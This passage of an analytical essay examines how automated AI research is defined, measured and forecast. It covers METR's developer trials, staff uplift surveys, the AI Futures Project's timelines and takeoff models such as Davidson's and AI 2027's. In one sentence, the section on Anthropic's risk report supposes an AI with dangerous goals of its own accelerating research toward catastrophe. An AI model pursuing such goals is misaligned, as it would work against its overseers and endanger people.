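The press coverage mostly emphasised the effect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) paired the announcement with an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published at the same time, warning that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and asking companies to slow down. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gave the definition accurately, but its headline suggested something larger. The emphasis began with OpenAI, which had called its statement *Research acceleration* and presented the figures as a snapshot of its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. eWeek was more careful, pointing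 out that 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measured how much work OpenAI gave to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

In the two cases above, people inferred a larger effect than the evidence of deployment supported. Anthropic made the opposite mistake when it assessed the danger of automated research. The threat in its *Risk Report* (2026) is an effect: AI could do research that "rapidly accelerates progress in technical fields", which might upset the balance of power between countries or, if the AI had dangerous goals of its own, lead to catastrophe. But Anthropic called the risk "very low" mainly on the basis of capability, judging that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was "far from being able to fully automate" the necessary research.

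METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. Suppose AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the research direction. No model would have replaced the researchers, yet progress could be massively faster.

METR also found the evidence about capability weak. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be much use, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same result as sixteen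 who thought it was 1%.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question again, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a no. Because Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied a higher risk, its follow-up could move the result only towards lower risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

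METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable, but its argument could fail for a later model.

By June 2026 Anthropic was making the argument that METR had found missing. The company wrote that even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions, a conservative reading of its evidence implied "compounding acceleration", because most progress comes from the incremental work that Claude already does well. METR's November estimate supports this, since it puts the start of Anthropic's faster progress four months before the risk report. However, causes other than AI probably contributed a lot at that stage.

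### METR's trial of developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested whether people who use AI tools every day can accurately judge how much faster the tools make them. The trial ran from February to June 2025.

Sixteen experienced programmers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded their screens as they worked.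 Because they had defined the tasks in advance, they could not appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces.

| | Change in working time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

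So a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the time saving of about 20% that the developers believed they had made.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. With AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but writing prompts, waiting and checking the output took more time than this saved.

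The trial measured how AI affected these developers' speed, but it is easy to misread as evidence that AI could not program. In preliminary tests by Becker and colleagues, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from the same projects without help, though they left out necessary tests and documentation. AI could therefore do much of the work, and developers chose to use it, yet it slowed them down. Citing the trial today as proof that AI does not help programmers is an even worse mistake, because the tools are now very different.

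### The 2026 follow-up

In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that people posted that new research had shown an 18% boost in productivity. The claim was wrong in several ways. The figure came from only ten developers, and METR had warned that the data were unreliable. It was also a reduction in time, and someone who needs 18% less time per task can do 22% more tasks, not 18% more.

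METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, partly because some developers refused to take part. In addition, between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI saves 31% overall, but if the developer holds back the last three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

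The same study can therefore produce a misleadingly high estimate if people quote the returning developers' result, or a misleadingly low one if they ignore the missing tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that newer models materially speed up developers.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

As trials became harder to run, estimates of uplift relied more on surveys. Anthropic polled fewer than 20 employees for each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The fourfold gain came from its larger March 2026 survey about Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, a sensible attempt to exclude work that people do only because AI makes it easy.

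It is hard to know how well that wording worked. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long the tasks they now do with AI would take by hand. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten might report a tenfold gain, even if the chart was barely worth building. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

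Records of actual work can mislead in the same way. METR (2026) analysed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that AI had sped up the tasks in them by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. The researcher responsible considered this a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain, because the transcripts contained only tasks for which people had chosen to use AI.

One crude way to correct Anthropic's poll is to assume that its staff were as overconfident as the developers in the first trial. Those developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it really made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold gain by 1.5 gives about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from the company's code output. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's staff had much more practice with AI and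 much better models, so their error could be smaller or larger.

### Uplift mistaken for progress

An accurate estimate of uplift is misleading if people take it as an estimate of progress. Anthropic put the overall gain from Mythos Preview well short of twofold and added, in a passage that Kwa of METR quotes, that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

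Even researchers at the leading companies can confuse uplift with progress. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters asked a few current and former researchers there how much AI assistance had multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress. The five answers ranged from a little over 1.05 to 2, with a median of 1.2. Based on the respondents' other answers, the forecasters thought that at least two of them had not understood the difference between speeding up researchers' labour and speeding up progress. If the median answer described labour, the progress multiplier would be about 1.1 by Greenblatt's formula.

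Five people are too few to show how common this confusion is. The forecasters also used their own judgement to lower the survey's figure, and put the multiplier at 1.05 for December 2024. A critic of the scenario worried that lowering the answers afterwards could hide a real speed-up. A better survey would ask people to estimate the uplift first, then explain how they converted it into an effect on progress. The forecasters said they would have corrected such answers less.

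### Questions to ask about a claim

Most of these misunderstandings could have been avoided by asking four questions about the claim:

- **Who does what?** "AI writes 90% of the code" should specify which company's code, whether it includes scripts that nobody keeps, and what people still do. If the claim is that a system *could* do the work, it should also specify how often the system succeeds and how much help it gets.
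- **Compared with what?** The comparison might be with the same people working without AI, with an older model or with last year's pace. For a claim about what AI can't do, the standard matters just as much. A model that falls short of replacing a researcher may still make one twice as fast.
- **Measured how?** A trial, a staff poll and a count of merged lines can give very different figures for the same team. It also matters whether the figure refers to time saved on tasks, the value of someone's work or the improvement of the models.
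- **Since when?** Anthropic's June essay compares its eightfold code output with 2024 in one place and with the whole period from 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was already rising during 2025, so including that year raises the baseline, and the same output becomes a somewhat smaller multiple of it.

Amodei's forecast would have been much easier to judge if it had answered these questions. He could have said, "By September 2025, Claude will write 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in a month, up from a few percent in early 2025, according to the company's records." Anthropic could have checked that quickly, and the claim would not have implied that the company would fire 90% of its engineers.

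## Which definition suits forecasting

A forecast of when AI will automate research requires a quantity whose trend is steady enough to extend, a value at which the milestone counts as met, and a way to check later whether AI reached that value. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions, which would have let people check its forecast before the final date. Capability, deployment and effect milestones each fall short on at least one of these requirements, so forecasters often combine them.

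### How wording changes an expert's forecast

Asking experts for a date avoids the need for a trend to extrapolate, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both were about capability. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

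Taken literally, this gap makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a gap like the 2023 one in a similar survey from 2016, which put the 50% date for occupations 122 years away, far later than the date for tasks.

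Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Respondents may have imagined employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder.

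Even the format of the question affected the estimates. Half the respondents estimated the chance that machines would reach the milestone within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away under the first format and 17 years away under the second.

Telling forecasters to ignore adoption is not enough to get a forecast of capability. It would be safer to ask about adoption in a separate question and to base the capability question on a specific test. Otherwise, when two forecasters give different dates, it is unclear whether they disagree about AI or have different events in mind.

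### From time horizons to uplift

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on trends. At first it extrapolated METR's time horizons to forecast the Automated Coder, which is AI as productive on its own as a company's human coders.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster than either had estimated. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, so the end point is not very clear. Lowering the requirement brings the date forward by about six months on its own, given his new estimate of a four-month doubling time.

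By August, Lifland and colleagues thought the method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about whether each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Ten doublings at four months each take 40 months, but if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all ten take 26 months. The two patterns are hard to tell apart from a few noisy measurements.

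The group's preferred method now starts from the uplift that AI gives a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the amount of help is uplift minus one. The simplest version of the method assumes that this amount doubles at regular intervals:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

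The table below changes one of these estimates at a time. The alternatives all come from figures the group considered.

| Estimate changed | Source of the alternative | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed: 32 instead of 20 | Median result of the group's full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time: 3.5 months instead of 5 | Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
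| Present uplift: 4 instead of 2 | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift: 1.04 instead of 2 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's second developer trial | April 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's new method has a clearer end point, and the exact choice of end point now matters much less, since raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only about four months. But the method starts from a less certain number, present uplift, which is hard to measure. Lowering that number from 4 to 1.04 delays the date by more than two and a half years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure.

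The uplift trend also doesn't match the Automated Coder milestone, because uplift describes how much AI helps engineers who are still at work, while an Automated Coder has to do the coding without them. Uplift could grow for a long time as AI gets better at most coding tasks, even if it remains poor at a few essential ones. The group's full model partly accounts for this by including how the difficulty of coding tasks varies.

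### What revenue adds

The group's third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder.

Revenue is a useful check on test scores and staff surveys because companies already record it and it depends on what customers will pay for. But a company can also raise its revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers or by increasing its profit margins. Forecasters also have to guess how much revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder, just as they have to guess the corresponding time horizon. AI Futures Project forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

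For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but the same person chose the estimates for each method, and the group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Similar dates from three forecasters working separately would be stronger evidence.

The forecasters shared methods, but their forecasts still differed widely. After adjusting the results with their own judgement, Kokotajlo put the median date in November 2027, Brendan Halstead in January 2029 and Lifland in January 2030. A chart by Lifland and colleagues shows Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070.

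### Assuming the fastest possible pace

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates were for the real world, where governments might slow AI down, or for a world where AI progressed as fast as was technically feasible. Its supporting documents implied the real world, but some of its forecasters were assuming the fastest feasible progress. The group now gives dates only for the fastest feasible progress, because it considers them more informative than a guess at how much slowdown there will be.

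Assuming that no one slows AI companies down separates a technical forecast from a political one. Someone who wants to know when the milestone will actually arrive has to add an estimate of any slowdown. The assumption also suits people who publish a forecast as a warning. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate research soon unless someone slows the companies down, and would like someone to do so.

But such a forecast is harder to score. If governments paused AI development in early 2027, a forecast for late 2027 would be neither right nor wrong. Even a small delay, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in July 2026, could cause arguments. In November, Lifland and colleagues used a looser condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which would let them ignore a pause that short.

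### How an effect changed a capability forecast

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, the earliest date in the group. This milestone covers choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could outdo top experts at virtually all mental work would arrive before 2028.

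The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR had found that Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year on the company's own capability index, up from about 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

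They then estimated new dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
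| Run the group's model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group ran its model many times with different assumptions, kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate, and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. This is sensible if the model is basically sound. But when something happens that a model gave a chance of less than 4%, the model may be wrong, and then the remaining runs are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues suspect that theirs was wrong somewhere, but they reached no strong conclusion about where. The date also moved later when they added a guess about the past and kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

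This problem affects the simpler methods less, and most of them still give dates in 2027. Even so, the group brought its forecasts forward by a year or more largely because of one estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's part of the speed-up would be a factor of only about 1.24, much closer to what the group had expected.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving the date earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but also thinks they should have moved their dates months ago, when the companies were already describing their pace. Both criticisms seem fair, because the evidence for an earlier date is good but does not establish how much earlier it should be.

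### Forecasting an acceleration directly

Forecasters can also predict an effect directly. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether the pace of AI progress would triple. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom METR called experts, and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

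METR defined the acceleration as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, and asked for the chance that this would happen before 2029. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have grown a millionfold in total. The acceleration would then require at least another millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

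The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked how these answers would change if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this capability result would close most of the gap between the two groups' medians. AI that beat people at day-long research tasks would make little difference, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

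The expert participants and the superforecasters both thought that even if AI were better than people at month-long research, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of tripling the pace in time. They were more divided about a stronger claim, that AI could replace human researchers. If a panel of experts agreed that it could, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

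The experts' answers may deserve more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less. However, Todd scored forecasts of ordinary progress, and METR's groups were so small that one or two people could change a median.

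METR's definition also shows how long a forecaster may have to wait to learn whether an effect occurred. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so a tripling that started then might not be confirmed until 2029. Someone would also have to decide which models with old algorithms were as capable as the new ones. METR proposed to settle this by imagining a panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. Although METR wrote the definition carefully, it saw signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

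### Why Ege Erdil expects a longer wait

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, put the median date for AI to automate all remote work about 20 years away. Erdil thought people who expected it within a few years had no suitable trend to extend, because models were becoming more impressive but nobody knew how impressive a model had to be to do most remote jobs.

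Erdil preferred to extrapolate revenue, using sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The end point was about $20 trillion a year, a rough estimate of the world's total pay for jobs that people can do remotely. If Nvidia's sales kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, annual sales had risen by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take 250 years. Erdil expected something in between, with growth slowing as sales increased.

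Erdil also doubted that AI could escape this trend by automating its own research first. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so it may be no easier to automate than other remote work. A shortage of chips for experiments and of real-world data would soon limit what more thinking could achieve. Erdil expected the first AI systems able to do all remote work to need at least as much computing as the brains of the people they replaced. The world might be able to afford that much computing in about 20 years if chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate.

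Events in 2026 have weakened part of this argument. Erdil did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate much until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress at one company has already accelerated substantially, while people still do most of the world's work. The argument about chips is less affected, because a doubling of speed is far less than the tenfold acceleration that Erdil thought chips and data would probably prevent.

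Erdil's date has also moved. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, the other guest, expected AI to automate research in 2027. Most of this 13-year gap may come from the choice of event, because AI could take over research at one company long before it could do everyone's job. Patel also compared their views on a single event, an explosion in AI progress that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the two dates suggest.

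### Forecasting a capability and checking an effect

A capability milestone is the most practical choice for a headline date, because test scores and estimates of uplift provide a trend to extrapolate. But it may be hard to confirm that the milestone has been reached, since no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to find out whether AI would do better alone. Forecasters could still be arguing in 2029 about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived in 2027.

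Deployment has better records, but its trend depends on what companies choose to do, and even a steady trend may not lead to full automation. Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, argues that even if AI did every task that people can specify, human researchers would still have the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If he is right, Anthropic's record of automated tasks could approach 100% without the company coming close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and extrapolating that record to late 2027 would give too early a date.

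People usually most want to predict effects, since faster AI progress is the main reason automated research matters. But effects are noisy, and even experts can disagree about whether one has already occurred. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of its earlier pace because of AI. That same week, Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. A forecast about that threshold would have been hard to resolve.

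Effects are more useful for intermediate predictions. The AI Futures Project's August model implied a probability for every size of speed-up in November, so METR's estimate could expose a problem with the model within three months. If the group had forecast only the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, it might have had to wait years to learn as much.

Anthropic's index could provide a similar check. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up research more and more should predict a gain of well over 29 points in the year to November 2027. Those who think the recent acceleration came mostly from a one-off improvement in reinforcement learning should predict a smaller gain, perhaps closer to the earlier 15 points. If Anthropic publishes the scores, both groups could see whose prediction was closer by the end of 2027, even if they still disagreed about how much of the gain was due to AI.

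## Which definition suits models of AI takeoff

A takeoff model describes a loop in which research effort and computing power produce better AI, and the better AI adds to the research effort. The model repeats this step to estimate how long AI would take to get from one level of ability to another. It therefore needs a figure for how much AI speeds up research at every level, including levels no system has reached.

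Modellers have two main ways of estimating how much AI speeds up research. Task-share models start from capability. They estimate what share of research tasks AI can do at each level of capability, then calculate the speed-up with a production function. Multiplier models start from the effect, estimating the speed-up at each milestone directly.

### Davidson's task-share model

Tom Davidson built an influential task-share model in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. In a slide presentation, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson describes several feedback loops. For example, better AI attracts investment and makes chips cheaper.

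Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. A simple calculation that left out AI's contribution gave a takeoff of eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raised this to about twelve, and adding AI's contribution cut it to five. When Davidson ran the model with many different assumptions, the median was 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy and 4.3 for tasks in AI research and chip development.

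In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. For a fixed mix of work, the maximum speedups under Amdahl's law would be 1.25 and 1.67 times. Davidson's estimates are slightly higher because the production function lets tasks partly substitute for one another.

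The word "readily" adds the conditions that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and reorganise their work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Readily *automating* a task also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. This is still a capability definition, since it doesn't require anyone to have made the change.

The one-year limit affects the length of takeoff. Davidson points out that the tasks in a job are hard to separate, and that firms usually take decades to reorganise work around partial automation. If they have only a year to reorganise, AI may have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it can readily do a fifth of it. The 20% milestone then comes later, closer to the 100% milestone, and takeoff looks shorter. With a ten-year limit, the same technology could have a much longer takeoff.

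Davidson separates this "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to more than 95% in about three years. If AI is safe to use, he expects the economy to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Within AI research, he expects the two takeoffs to stay close together, because laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems.

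### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model represents the automation of coding as the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and it treats research taste separately. This share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The group set the curve to level off above 100% so that AI can eventually do every coding task, rather than only getting closer to that point.

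Better coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster, and better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland's median estimate in August 2026 was that a company's best researchers get four times as much value from an experiment as its median researchers. The model needs a separate measure of taste because a task share would count excellent and mediocre researchers equally when they do the same task.

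Because a shortage of chips limits what faster coding can add, improvements in taste provide most of the acceleration in the model's fastest takeoffs.

### The AI 2027 multipliers

For the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to cross each gap between milestones without AI's help or more computing power. They also estimated the progress multiplier, for algorithms alone, at the start and end of each gap.

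| Gap between milestones | Years of human-only research | Progress multiplier, start to end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

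In this forecast, a superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. A superintelligent AI meets roughly that standard on every cognitive task. Between milestones, the multiplier grows by a constant percentage for each year's worth of human research completed, so more than a century of human research takes about a year in the model.

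That year is not comparable with Davidson's three because most of Davidson's takeoff happens before AI can do every cognitive task, while the *AI 2027* takeoff begins with a superhuman coder and ends far beyond human ability. Davidson's best guess was also that it would take less than a year to go from AI that can do every cognitive task to superintelligence.

The multipliers come mostly from judgement. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, then estimated how much this would speed up research. For example, a laboratory could give all its chips to one team at a time, which they thought would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. It could also run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they wasted computing power. Multiplying these gains gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

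The same method gave Kokotajlo and Lifland a figure of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they considered too high. They settled on 25 after two other methods, both using surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24. One started with Forethought's interviews, in which researchers estimated on average that 30 fast copies of every employee would speed up overall progress roughly fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a figure for algorithms alone, then multiplied by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the best researcher. The other method used the same factor of 2.5, so the agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker support for 25 than it looks.

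### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such large multipliers require AI to speed up almost every part of research. By Amdahl's law, research can go 2,000 times as fast only if the work AI doesn't speed up originally took less than 0.05% of researchers' time, or about a minute in a 40-hour week.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this objection. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments, and AI doesn't speed up that half. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, when research also involves collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and much else. Excelling at one of these will not always make up for being slow at another.

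In the comments, Newman gave the example of AI that is far better than people at 190 out of 200 research activities but no help with the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt answered that such a system would not be a superhuman AI researcher under the forecast's definition, which requires it to match the best people at whatever would otherwise hold research back and to work 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland broadly agreed, though the definition allows the system to be slightly worse at a few activities.

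Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the objection in its original form. But a milestone that covers every research activity is harder to reach, so he thought it might take longer. He also still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, because even small obstacles, such as a shortage of data, would prevent a 2,000-fold speed-up.

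The reply works because it makes the capability milestone stricter. Anyone who uses the multiplier of 25 therefore has to apply it only once AI can do everything researchers do, not when AI writes all the code or does 95% of the tasks.

The reply also leaves the shortage of chips unresolved. Greenblatt thought AI might eventually make experiments more than 100 times as useful with the same computing power, extrapolating from a guess that a company's best employees use compute about ten times as well as its median ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on TasteVal relative to the best human experts, far below 100. Greenblatt thought the *AI 2027* multipliers were too high but the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a slower takeoff.

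### One laboratory, two models

Suppose a laboratory would need 12 years of human-only research to reach full automation. AI can already do half of its research tasks, 20 times as fast as people. If we ignore chips for simplicity, Amdahl's law implies that research now goes 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, and that it will go 20 times as fast once AI does all the tasks.

In the task-share model, the share of tasks AI can do rises steadily as research advances. The multiplier model has the same starting and final speeds, but speed rises between them in equal percentage increases, as in *AI 2027*.

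| Human-only years completed | Share of tasks AI can do | Speed in the task-share model | Speed in the multiplier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 75% | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 87.5% | 5.9 | 11.1 |
| 12 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Full automation takes about 41 months in the task-share model and 29 in the multiplier model. Both models have the same speed-up today and at full automation, but in the task-share model most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks.

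Something similar happened when the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* timelines model in December 2025. The old model estimated intermediate speed-ups by interpolating between present speed-ups and that of a superhuman coder, and its estimates were much higher than the new model's. A bug caused about half of the difference. The lower intermediate speed-ups, together with a correction for ideas becoming harder to find, delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years.

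Evidence since then has fit the old model better. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up of about 1.7 that METR attributed to AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under their newer model, it had been very unlikely. One uncertain estimate from one company cannot establish the shape of the curve, but it suggests that the newer model may have put too much of the acceleration near the end.

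Each kind of model also handles some cases badly. If AI never learns to do the last 5% of the tasks, the task-share model automatically gives a final speed of about 10 instead of 20. In the multiplier model, the laboratory never reaches the milestone, and the forecaster needs a new estimate of the speed it does reach. But if AI chooses experiments twice as informative as those people would choose, a multiplier can double to 40, while the task share is already 100% and cannot rise.

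Task shares are therefore the better starting point while people still do part of the work, because a modeller who uses them has to specify which part. A model also needs a direct estimate of effect for research taste, where AI can improve on people as well as replace them. The AI Futures Model combines the two, which seems right even if its numbers were too cautious.

### What goes wrong when a model mixes definitions

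A modeller can easily treat work that AI could do as work it is already doing. Davidson's model leaves out the delay between developing AI and using it, so Davidson adjusted the results by eye. The delay matters most when takeoff is fast. Davidson gave a 20% chance that takeoff across the economy would last less than about ten months, which is shorter than the year that the word "readily" allows for adjustment.

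Even a modest delay in deploying AI can postpone full automation by more than the length of the delay. If the laboratory in the task-share example always works with the AI it had six months earlier, full automation takes about 50 months instead of 41, because using each system later also delays the development of the next one.

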